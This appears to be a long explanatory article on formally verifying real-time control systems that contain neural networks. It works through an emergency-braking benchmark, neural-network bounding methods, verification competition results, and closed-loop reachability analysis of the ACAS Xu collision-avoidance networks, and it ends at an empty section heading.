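# Formal verification of real-time systems that include machine-learning components: techniques and limits

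## What would it mean to verify a real-time system that contains a neural network?

A real-time system is a computer system that has to produce the right output on time. Flight controls, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes are examples. The encyclopedia article *Real-Time Systems* treats timing as part of correctness, so a system with no deadline is not a real-time system, however fast it runs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property in every case the model allows. Many real-time systems now use neural networks for tasks such as finding obstacles in camera images or choosing a manoeuvre. Nobody wrote down the rules by which such a network turns its input into its output, so it is hard to say what a proof about the system should establish.

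Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it can cause a disaster, as when a car must stop for an obstacle, and soft if missing it is only a nuisance, as with a slow web page. The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take to run on given hardware. A hard deadline must also allow for delays outside this bound, such as the time a task waits for a sensor reading or for its turn on the processor, and the seconds the brakes need to stop the car after the command goes out.

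Control software repeats one cycle. A sensor takes a reading, a program computes a command from it, and an actuator such as a brake carries the command out. The control period is the time from one repetition to the next, so a controller running at 20 Hz has a period of 50 milliseconds. Control engineers call the physical thing under control the plant, and they call the whole cycle a closed loop, because each command changes the plant and the changed plant produces the next reading. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop for a camera-driven machine as a single equation:

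x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

Here x(k) is the state of the machine at step k, such as its position and speed, and e(k) is everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. P is the camera, which turns both into an image. C is the controller, which contains the neural network and turns the image into a command. D is the equations of motion.

For verification, a neural network is a formula with many constants. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Layers of these units feed into one another. Training sets the weights and biases. Once training stops, they are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. If a network keeps learning in service, a proof about its current weights no longer applies after the next update.

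The trained network is therefore a definite object for a proof, but it doesn't include a statement of what it is meant to do. A programmer who writes "if the gap is under 30 metres, brake" provides a rule that a proof can start from, whereas 100,000 trained weights contain no such rule. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, add that engineers train a network on a finite set of examples but expect good outputs on inputs outside that set, and that slight changes to an input can produce badly wrong outputs.

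### Proof and testing

Testing runs the system on chosen cases, so it can find failures but can't rule them out in cases that weren't run. With a camera, there are many such cases. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible levels per pixel, can take about 10^2466 different values. Most of those are noise that no road would produce, but nobody has a list of the images a road could produce. André Platzer and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University argue that autonomous systems have become too complex for testing alone to establish safety, and that formal verification helps by ruling out whole classes of bad behaviour at design time.

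A proof avoids the counting problem by working on ranges. The verifier (the program that attempts the proof) computes an interval that contains the command for every speed between, say, 19 and 21 m/s, rather than the command at exactly 20 m/s. The verifier needs a specification, which is the property to be proved, written precisely enough for a machine to check. "The car drives safely" is too vague, but "the distance stays above zero until the speed reaches zero" is a specification once someone also fixes the starting states to which it applies. A counterexample is a particular case in which the specification fails.

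A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Suppose a car always stops with at least 1 m to spare, and a verifier that rounds its ranges outwards computes that the final gap lies between −0.5 m and 6 m. This range is correct because it contains all the true gaps, but it also includes collisions, so the verifier can only return "unknown". It is sound but not complete. The procedure in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) works this way and can return only "safe" or "uncertain". A complete verifier would split the starting states into smaller groups and compute again, until it had proved the property for every group or found a counterexample.

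Soundness is relative to the model. If the equations of motion are wrong, a sound verifier's proof is correct for the model but may not hold for the real car.

### A car that must brake

An automatic emergency braking system, published as a benchmark, has nearly all the relevant parts and is small enough to work through by hand. A car approaches a stationary vehicle and has to stop before hitting it. Tran and colleagues verified an early version in which the controller received the distance as a number, 15 times a second. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a design in which one network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the braking network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with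 a score, over 1,000 runs in the driving simulator CARLA. The score favoured stopping between 1 and 3 m short of the obstacle.

Cai and colleagues made a verification benchmark out of this design, with the loop running at 20 Hz. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, set out its constants in full. The state is a pair, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The braking command u lies between 0 and 1. Every 50 ms the state changes as follows:

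d(next) = d − 0.05 · v

v(next) = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u)

The car may start at any distance d from 0 to 60 m and any speed v from 0 to 30 m/s. It fails if d reaches zero while the car is still moving, and it succeeds once v reaches zero. The image is 32 by 32 pixels. The braking network has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 ReLU units, with roughly 122,000 weights and biases in total.

The constants show how a proof can be about the wrong car. Cai and colleagues print the deceleration as 0.009u + 0.0042, next to quantities in metres and seconds. If those numbers are in metres per second squared, the car needs about 15 km to stop from 20 m/s. Akinwande and colleagues took the constants 2.53 and 5.40 from the released model. The two versions agree if the printed numbers are the speed lost in one 50 ms step, as a fraction of 30 m/s (5.40 × 0.05 / 30 = 0.009). Both sets of constants make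 a well-formed model, so a verifier cannot determine which set describes a real car.

At full braking u is 1, and the car loses 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s of speed every second. A car that slows at a steady rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. From 20 m/s that is 400 / 15.86 = 25.2 m. (The benchmark's own equations give 25.7 m, because they hold the speed constant within each step. That error is on the safe side.) If the brakes respond only after a delay τ, the car first travels up to v · τ metres at its old speed:

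stopping distance = v · τ + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, each 50 ms of delay therefore lengthens the stopping distance by up to 1 m. In the benchmark the increase is closer to 0.7 m, because the modelled car slows at 2.53 m/s² even without a braking command.

Because of that built-in deceleration, the car comes to rest within 11.9 seconds even from 30 m/s, whatever the network does, so the difficulty is in proving that it stops in time. From 20 m/s, the car stops in 79 m with no braking command and in 25.2 m under full braking, so the network's commands matter only at distances between the two. Closer than 25.2 m, no controller could prevent the crash. Over the whole range of starting states, the crash is unavoidable in just under a third. "The car always stops in time" is therefore a false specification, and a true one has to name the starting states from which the car will stop in time.

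### Five claims in one sentence

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, needs 25.2 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 4.8 m. No single technique can prove that the car stops before the obstacle. Tran, Xiang and Johnson separate proofs about the learned component alone from proofs about the whole controlled system. A car that relies on a camera and must respond by a deadline needs a finer division, into claims about the network, the control loop, the images, the deadline and the compiled program. Each of these can reduce the 4.8 m margin.

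A claim about the network might be that, for every distance estimate between 25 and 30 m and every speed between 19 and 21 m/s, the braking command is at least 0.9. This claim describes a function of two numbers and doesn't include the car's motion or timing. If the command stayed at 0.9 throughout, the car would need 27.1 m to stop, so accepting 0.9 instead of 1 reduces the margin by 1.8 m. The claim also assumes that the property and ranges were chosen correctly, since a network could satisfy it and still release the brake at 15 m, which is outside the range.

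The claim about the loop, which closes that gap, is that from every starting state in a stated set, repeatedly applying the network and the equations of motion brings the speed to zero while the distance is still positive. This depends on the equations of motion. Tran and colleagues fitted their car model to the simulator and compared runs of the two, which is a reasonable check, but it is testing rather than proof. If a wet road cuts full braking from 7.93 to 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof is still correct.

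Both claims so far take the distance estimate for granted. A claim about images would be that, for every picture the camera could deliver at a given distance, the estimate is close to the true distance. This claim is hard even to specify. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring that all images with a car 5 m ahead "are predicted as such". Nobody has a mathematical description of that set of images, because it depends on the other car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

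Researchers make the claim precise by replacing it with a different one. They can replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that generates images from the state, and prove the property for every image the surrogate can generate. Or they can adopt a perception contract, an assumed bound on the error of the estimate, and prove that the car stops whenever the bound holds. How much either proof shows about the real car depends on how accurately the surrogate or the bound describes the car's perception. Cai and colleagues say that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. In the example, if the estimated distance is 1 m too long, the car can travel 1 m further before it brakes.

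The benchmark's equations leave out the deadline. They apply each command in the same step in which the camera took the image, as if computing took no time. On a real processor, the computation takes part of the 50 ms step, and other software competes for the same hardware. Verification therefore has to prove that the time from image to brake command stays under a stated bound on every cycle. A good average is not enough, because a single late command at the wrong moment could be unsafe. The proof assumes an accurate model of the processor and a full list of the other tasks running on it. If the best available bound is a whole period, the loop proof has to be redone with commands that arrive one step late, a delay in which the car can travel up to 1 m.

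Proofs about networks usually treat them as functions on real numbers, but a car runs machine code that rounds every result. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, compilers rearrange operations, and engineers often convert a network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs faster. Verification therefore also needs the claim that the compiled program's output stays within a stated distance of the function in the proof. This claim assumes that the compiler and the chip work as documented. The verifier is also a program, with rounding errors of its own. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and make the deciding comparisons in 64-bit, and they do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the library that computes the bounds.

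A proof of the whole sentence needs all five claims, and they have to fit together. If the loop proof tolerates an error of 1 m in the distance estimate, but the vision network's error is only proved to be below 1.5 m, the two results together prove nothing about the car. Similarly, a timing bound of 60 ms is too loose for a loop proof that allows only 50 ms. Even when the claims fit, the result depends on the road, the camera and the chip behaving as modelled, which mathematics cannot establish.

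Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, thought it unrealistic to expect every part of an autonomous machine to be verified. They compared the task to proving every desirable behaviour of a processor with billions of transistors, and expected more from designs that monitor the machine as it runs. Their argument has less force against verifying one property of a car with two state variables, which needs only a few specifications, most of which can be written down. Monitoring is still useful for some of the assumptions that such a proof leaves unchecked. A car can measure its own deceleration and time its own computations on every cycle. Checking whether the current image resembles those the network can handle is harder, and Cai and Koutsoukos originally used their braking system to study that problem.

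## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

The claim that the braking command is at least 0.9 over a range of distance estimates and speeds is an input-output property. In such a property, each input may take any value in a stated interval, and the outputs must satisfy a linear condition. The intervals form a box with one dimension per input, which for the braking network is a rectangle.

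For networks that classify images, the usual input-output property is local robustness. The box contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε. The condition is that the correct class scores highest. Many benchmarks set ε to 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step on the scale image files use for pixel values.

Some natural requirements don't have this form because they compare two runs of the same network. An example is "At the same speed, a shorter distance never produces weaker braking." VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, could not express such comparisons until version 2.0 came out in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). That year's competition included 50 monotonicity properties of aircraft collision-avoidance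 networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

### Bounding the output

The main proof methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. Write a for x1 + x2 and b for x1 − x2.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges layer by layer, and its simplest version uses intervals. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The bound y ≤ 4 is correct but too weak, so a verifier using only intervals would return "unknown".

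The bound is loose because intervals do not record that a and b depend on the same inputs. a reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and b reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer. The advantage of intervals is that they take little computation, about as much as running the network twice.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit passes z on unchanged. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. Either way the function is a straight line over the whole range, and the verifier needs no approximation. A unit is undecided if its range crosses zero, and for such a unit these bounds hold:

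α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still too weak for the proof.

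CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for networks of many layers by working backwards from the output. It starts with the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU in that layer with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. The final linear function is easy to maximise over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the function larger.

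The slope α of the lower line is a free choice that affects the bound. With α = 1/2 for both units, the lower bound on y is x1, which can be as low as −1. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, which is exact. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every choice of α gives a correct bound, so a poor search can only loosen the bound.

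### Carrying sets through the network

Other verifiers propagate a geometric set, such as a zonotope, through the layers. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Matrix multiplication turns one zonotope into another exactly, so a and b keep their shared dependence on x1 and x2. For an undecided ReLU, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient to cover the gap between them. In the example, ReLU(a) becomes a/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is the new coefficient. Doing the same for b gives a range for y from −1 to 3, with the same upper bound as CROWN's.

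A star set also uses a centre and vectors, but it allows any linear inequalities on the coefficients. A verifier can therefore cut a star along the line where a ReLU's input is zero and handle each side exactly. The lines a = 0 and b = 0 cut the input square into four triangles, on which y equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. The largest value of y on any triangle is 2, which proves the property.

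The exact method can also return the complete set of inputs that break a property, which shows an engineer how widespread a fault is. But every undecided unit can double the number of stars. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, therefore starts with looser sets that it does not split, and uses exact ones only if the looser sets fail to prove the property.

### Exact encodings and branch and bound

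An exact encoding hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided unit with input z and output r, the encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u · δ, r ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

These constraints force r = z if δ is 1 and r = 0 if δ is 0. The verifier then adds the opposite of the property, y > 2.5, and runs the solver. A solution would be a counterexample, but none exists here, so the property holds.

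If the solver lets δ take fractional values in this encoding, the largest r it can reach is z/2 + 1, the same upper line as in the linear relaxation, and the bound on y is again 3. Requiring δ to be a whole number provides all the extra precision, but it also makes the problem slow to solve. Satisfiability solvers instead treat each unit as a logical choice in which either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0.

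Branch and bound combines case splits with cheap bounds, and it stops splitting wherever the bound is already good enough. In the example, the verifier first splits on the sign of a:

- If a ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = ReLU(b) ≤ 2. This case needs no further work.
- If a ≥ 0, the first unit passes a on, and the relaxation of the other unit gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This is too weak, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of b.
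- With a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- With a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Three final cases cover the whole square, while full enumeration would need four. Full enumeration needs up to 2^k cases for k undecided units, so stopping early matters much more in a real network. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the verifier could return x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample, because y is 2 there.

A verifier can also split the input box. If it cuts the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 and recomputes the linear relaxation on each strip, the bounds on y are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. All are below 2.5, which proves the property without fixing the sign of any unit. Splitting works because a smaller box gives narrower ranges for a and b, and therefore tighter lines.

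The two ways of splitting differ in completeness. Input splitting cannot prove the true statement y ≤ 2, however small the boxes, because the relaxed bound stays slightly above 2 on any box that contains the corner x1 = x2 = 1. Splitting on the signs of a and b proves it in three cases, but input splitting is often faster when a network has few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

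### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version uses 45 small neural networks and selects one based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach similar altitudes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

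One standard property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, close and flying towards the aircraft. The starting conditions are a box, with a range for each of the five inputs. The conclusion is that some other score is lower than the one for "clear of conflict", which a verifier can check with linear inequalities. The property is useful because an engineer can see why it matters without looking at the network, and because it covers every encounter in a range of distances, angles and speeds.

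Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proofs about these networks in 2017, using a solver called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. The solver temporarily allows mismatches between a unit's recorded input and output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing, so in many proofs it never splits most of the units.

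Those first proofs took from seconds to days each, and some did not finish. By 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu instances, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved them all. The property holds in 139 instances, and the tools found an input that violates it in the other 47. PyRAT took less than six seconds on each of the first 55 instances.

Faster hardware explains part of that gain, but probably not most of it, since the tool nnenum solved 98.4% of the instances without a graphics processor. Branching also matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN bounds without branching, solved 49.5%.

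### What the annual competition measures

The ACAS Xu figures come from VNN-COMP, which researchers have run every year since 2020 to compare verifiers under equal conditions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances with a total limit of six hours. Teams choose among cloud computers of equal cost, and the organisers run every tool. Teams must commit to their tools' settings before they see the final test sets.

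A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many instances from dominating the total.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A property counted as "solved" may therefore not have been proved. SobolBox, for instance, samples many inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. It received credit for proving 115 ACAS Xu properties in 2026, although its author describes such answers as unsound.

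α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools in the 2025 competition, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN computes CROWN-style bounds on a graphics processor, and its β component takes into account the sign choices made during branch and bound. It won again at the 2026 competition in Lisbon, against twelve other tools, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points.

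Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main track, which is good evidence from testing but doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. That could favour its own tool, but Vibecheck either beat that tool or finished within about 6 points of it on each of the seven. The two years' totals are a poor measure of progress because the 2025 main track had only 16 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues suggest benchmarks for tracking year-to-year progress as one idea for future competitions.

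In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Nearly a third of those instances came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and without it the share is 91%. The table shows results for nine of the benchmarks. A dash means the organisers list no result for the tool.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
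| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10.0% | – |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 96.9% | 76.2% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% | 90.5% | – |
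| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% | – |

The people who propose a benchmark choose its instances, so these percentages don't estimate a verifier's chance of success on a typical property. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images on which basic CROWN bounds already give a proof. This explains why SuperSimple found counterexamples but no proofs on either benchmark.

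### Why size alone does not predict difficulty

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, even though that network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But for a network with only 275 parameters, PyRAT proved none of the properties, and the eight instances it solved were all counterexamples.

Part of the explanation is that the boxes are small. Each VGGNet-16 property concerns one photograph. In the narrowest properties only a single pixel may change, so the box has zero width in nearly all of its 150,528 dimensions. Other properties let every pixel change, but only around its value in that photograph. If each pixel value can move up or down by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the box covers less than 1% of the range in each dimension. For the 1,024-pixel images in the braking example, such a box would contain about one part in 10^2156 of all possible images.

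An ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters. The properties in the 275-parameter benchmark are similarly broad, covering ring-shaped regions of a drone's state space in which a controller has to keep the drone stable. The proofs about VGGNet-16 therefore show that verifiers can process a very large network, but they establish much less about how the network behaves in use.

The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can cover a large region by dividing it into smaller boxes. Splitting each input's range into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for the two inputs of the braking network, 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10^1024 for a 32-by-32 image. This helps explain the good results on image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The lattice networks have only two inputs, but their parameter counts overstate their size because many of their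 weights are zero.

A property can be easy to verify even when the network has many inputs, as long as the initial bounds are tight. The malware classifiers have about 4,000 inputs, yet SuperSimple solved 99.3% of their instances without splitting.

Undecided units matter more directly, because each one loosens the bounds and may force a split. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so enumerating every case could mean checking 2^300, or about 10^90. In a small enough box, most units keep the same sign throughout, and the verifier can treat them exactly. This is probably why a tool can handle VGGNet-16 when only a few pixels change.

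The number of undecided units can change even when the function stays the same. Suppose a unit's input z lies between 1 and 3, so the unit outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z for every z, but it contains two undecided ReLU units, whose inputs both range from −1 to 1. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this kind of rewriting to make known instances harder. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each still solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 78.3% and SuperSimple 43.3%.

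Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. In certified training, engineers add a penalty based on the network's computed bounds, which pushes the weights towards values that keep those bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen used certified training on two image classifiers of the same design, one for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and the other for changes of up to 8/255. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the 2/255 network but only 1.34% for the 8/255 network, even though each side of the input box was four times as long for the 8/255 network.

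Some of that difference arises because the 8/255 network classifies only 57% of the unchanged images correctly, against 84% for the other, and a misclassified image is itself a counterexample. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate still falls from about 7.9% to 2.3%. The stronger training therefore seems to make verification easier, but it also makes the network much less accurate. Making the networks wider more than doubled the timeout rate at 2/255 and left it almost unchanged at 8/255, so the effect of size also depends on the training.

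The competition benchmark most similar to the braking network is a controller for taxiing aircraft with four inputs and 203,000 parameters. It is larger than the braking network, yet eight tools, not counting SobolBox, solved all 60 of its instances in 2026. Current tools should therefore easily be able to prove that the braking command stays above 0.9 over a range of distances and speeds, if that is true. The vision network that supplies the distance has 1,024 inputs, and the same tools can realistically prove properties of it only in small boxes around individual images.

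## Does a proof about the network carry over to the system it controls?

A proof about a network's output does not by itself show that the machine is safe, because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s, and the command is 0.9 instead of 1 for the first second and 1 after that. At the end of that second, the car is 0.54 m/s faster and 0.27 m closer to the obstacle than it would be under full braking. It needs 1.1 m more to stop. The same error in the last half-second before stopping would add only about 7 cm.

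A bound on the command therefore cannot establish safety unless it is combined with the equations of motion. The early error also takes the car into states it would not have reached under full braking, and these may lie outside the ranges for which the proof about the network holds.

The same gap exists for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most proofs about them concern a single run of a network. A proof that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead doesn't show that the turn comes early enough, or that the command won't change a few seconds later.

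### Following the loop one period at a time

Closed-loop reachability computes, for each moment, a set that contains every state the system could be in. The methods in this section assume that the controller receives the true state as numbers, without a camera. The verifier begins with a set of starting states and repeats three steps:

1. It bounds the network's output over the current set, using the methods for networks on their own.
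2. It holds that range of commands fixed for one control period, because the real controller doesn't change its command until the next reading.
3. It encloses the motion of the plant over the period, for every state and command in the ranges.

Suppose the car is 29 to 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 19.5 to 20 m/s, and the verifier has shown that the command is between 0.9 and 1. After 50 ms, the distance is between 28 and 29.03 m and the speed is between 19.10 and 19.63 m/s. The verifier then bounds the network's output over this new box and repeats the step. The proof is complete if the whole set reaches zero speed before any part of it reaches zero distance. The modelled car always stops within 11.9 seconds, so 238 repetitions are enough for any starting state.

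This is a reach-avoid specification, which requires every run to reach a goal set (here, the states with zero speed) and never enter an unsafe set.

The third step is easy for the car because its equations of motion are linear. The equations for most machines contain products and trigonometric functions. For example, a simple wheeled robot moving at speed v and at an angle θ to an axis moves along that axis at v · cos θ. A common way to enclose such motion is a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. If θ is within 0.1 radians of zero, cos θ equals 1 − θ²/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.000005. The polynomial records how the later state depends on the starting state, so only the small interval is imprecise. A polynomial of higher degree makes the interval smaller but takes longer to compute.

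Polynomial zonotopes do a similar job with sets. They extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the coefficients, so their edges can curve to follow the shapes that nonlinear motion produces. An ordinary zonotope would have to cover those shapes with a larger set.

### Why the sets grow

Each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so any looseness carries over and can grow. A system with one state variable is enough to show how fast this happens. Let x be the distance from a target position, and let the controller be a network with two ReLU units:

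u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

x(next) = x + 0.1 · u

The network's output always equals −x, so x shrinks by 10% in every period. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.12 of the target after 20 periods.

A verifier that uses plain intervals finds the exact range of u, −1 to 1. It then adds 0.1 · u to x as if the two were independent. This allows x = 1 together with u = 1, which can't happen, and gives a next range of −1.1 to 1.1. The range grows by 10% per period and reaches ±6.7 after 20 periods. The enclosure is still correct, but it doesn't rule out x growing without bound, even though the system is stable.

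One remedy is to split the starting set. If the verifier cuts it into 20 pieces of width 0.1 and follows each piece separately, all the final ranges lie within ±0.45. As with splitting a network's inputs, the number of pieces multiplies with every extra state variable. Halving each side of a twelve-variable box gives 4,096 pieces.

Another remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. With the linear bounds from CROWN, the command on the first step lies between −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5. Substituting these bounds into the equation of motion gives a next range of −0.95 to 0.95. The range now shrinks by 5% per period and ends at ±0.36 without splitting.

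The verifier has to track dependence between steps as well as within them. If it reduces its result to a box after every period, the box contains every pairing of its distances and speeds. The network may brake weakly only for the most distant cars, but the verifier still has to combine that weak command with the nearest and fastest car in the box. Symbolic analysis avoids this by treating several periods as one problem and linking the state at the end of each period to the state at the start of the next. This requires one copy of the network for every period, which adds many more undecided ReLU units.

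The verifier can also work backward. It starts from the unsafe set, computes which states could lead into it one period earlier, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets contains a starting state, the system is safe over that number of periods. A ReLU network can't simply run in reverse, because a unit outputs zero for every negative input. Rober, Katz and colleagues avoid this problem in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) by using ordinary forward bounds on the network to enclose the earlier states.

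Akinwande and colleagues note in their work on camera-driven systems that forward and backward analyses both accumulate error over the horizon, the number of steps the proof covers. For some problems, though, backward analysis gives tighter sets.

### The aircraft networks in closed loop

Bak and Tran used backward analysis to try to prove what ACAS Xu is meant to ensure, that the aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally of an intruder at the same altitude. They made assumptions that favoured the system, including perfect sensors, exact and immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

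The method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network. The network therefore receives only a finite number of inputs, and the verifier can run the network on each one instead of bounding its output. Rounding also makes the backward steps practical. The system has only five commands, and for each command the equations of motion are linear and can be solved backward in time.

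The verifier divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces, each with a command already in force. For each piece, it computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the grid cells in which a network gives that command. It repeated this until no cells were left or it reached a cell more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, beyond the system's operating range.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the first cases on the original networks without rounding, and these also ended in collisions. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but that is already too late. In a worse case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turns it back into that path, so the aircraft would have been safer without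 the system.

Random testing would have had trouble finding some of these cases. Bak and Tran's simulations averaged 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. At that rate, a tester would need about 21 million runs to find one collision of the second kind. The backward search also found a collision involving an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest in any collision across all 300 million simulations was flying at 452.

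With the aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method did prove safety, in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But the proof applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Neither limit affects the collisions that Bak and Tran found, which occur in the original networks and at the moments checked.

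The networks come from an early prototype, which compressed a large lookup table by a factor of about 1,000. The finding covers those networks but not the table. Bak and Tran suggest that a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, so that a proof about the rounded system would apply to the system that flies. That would work only for controllers with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid cells.

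### What the tools could do in 2026

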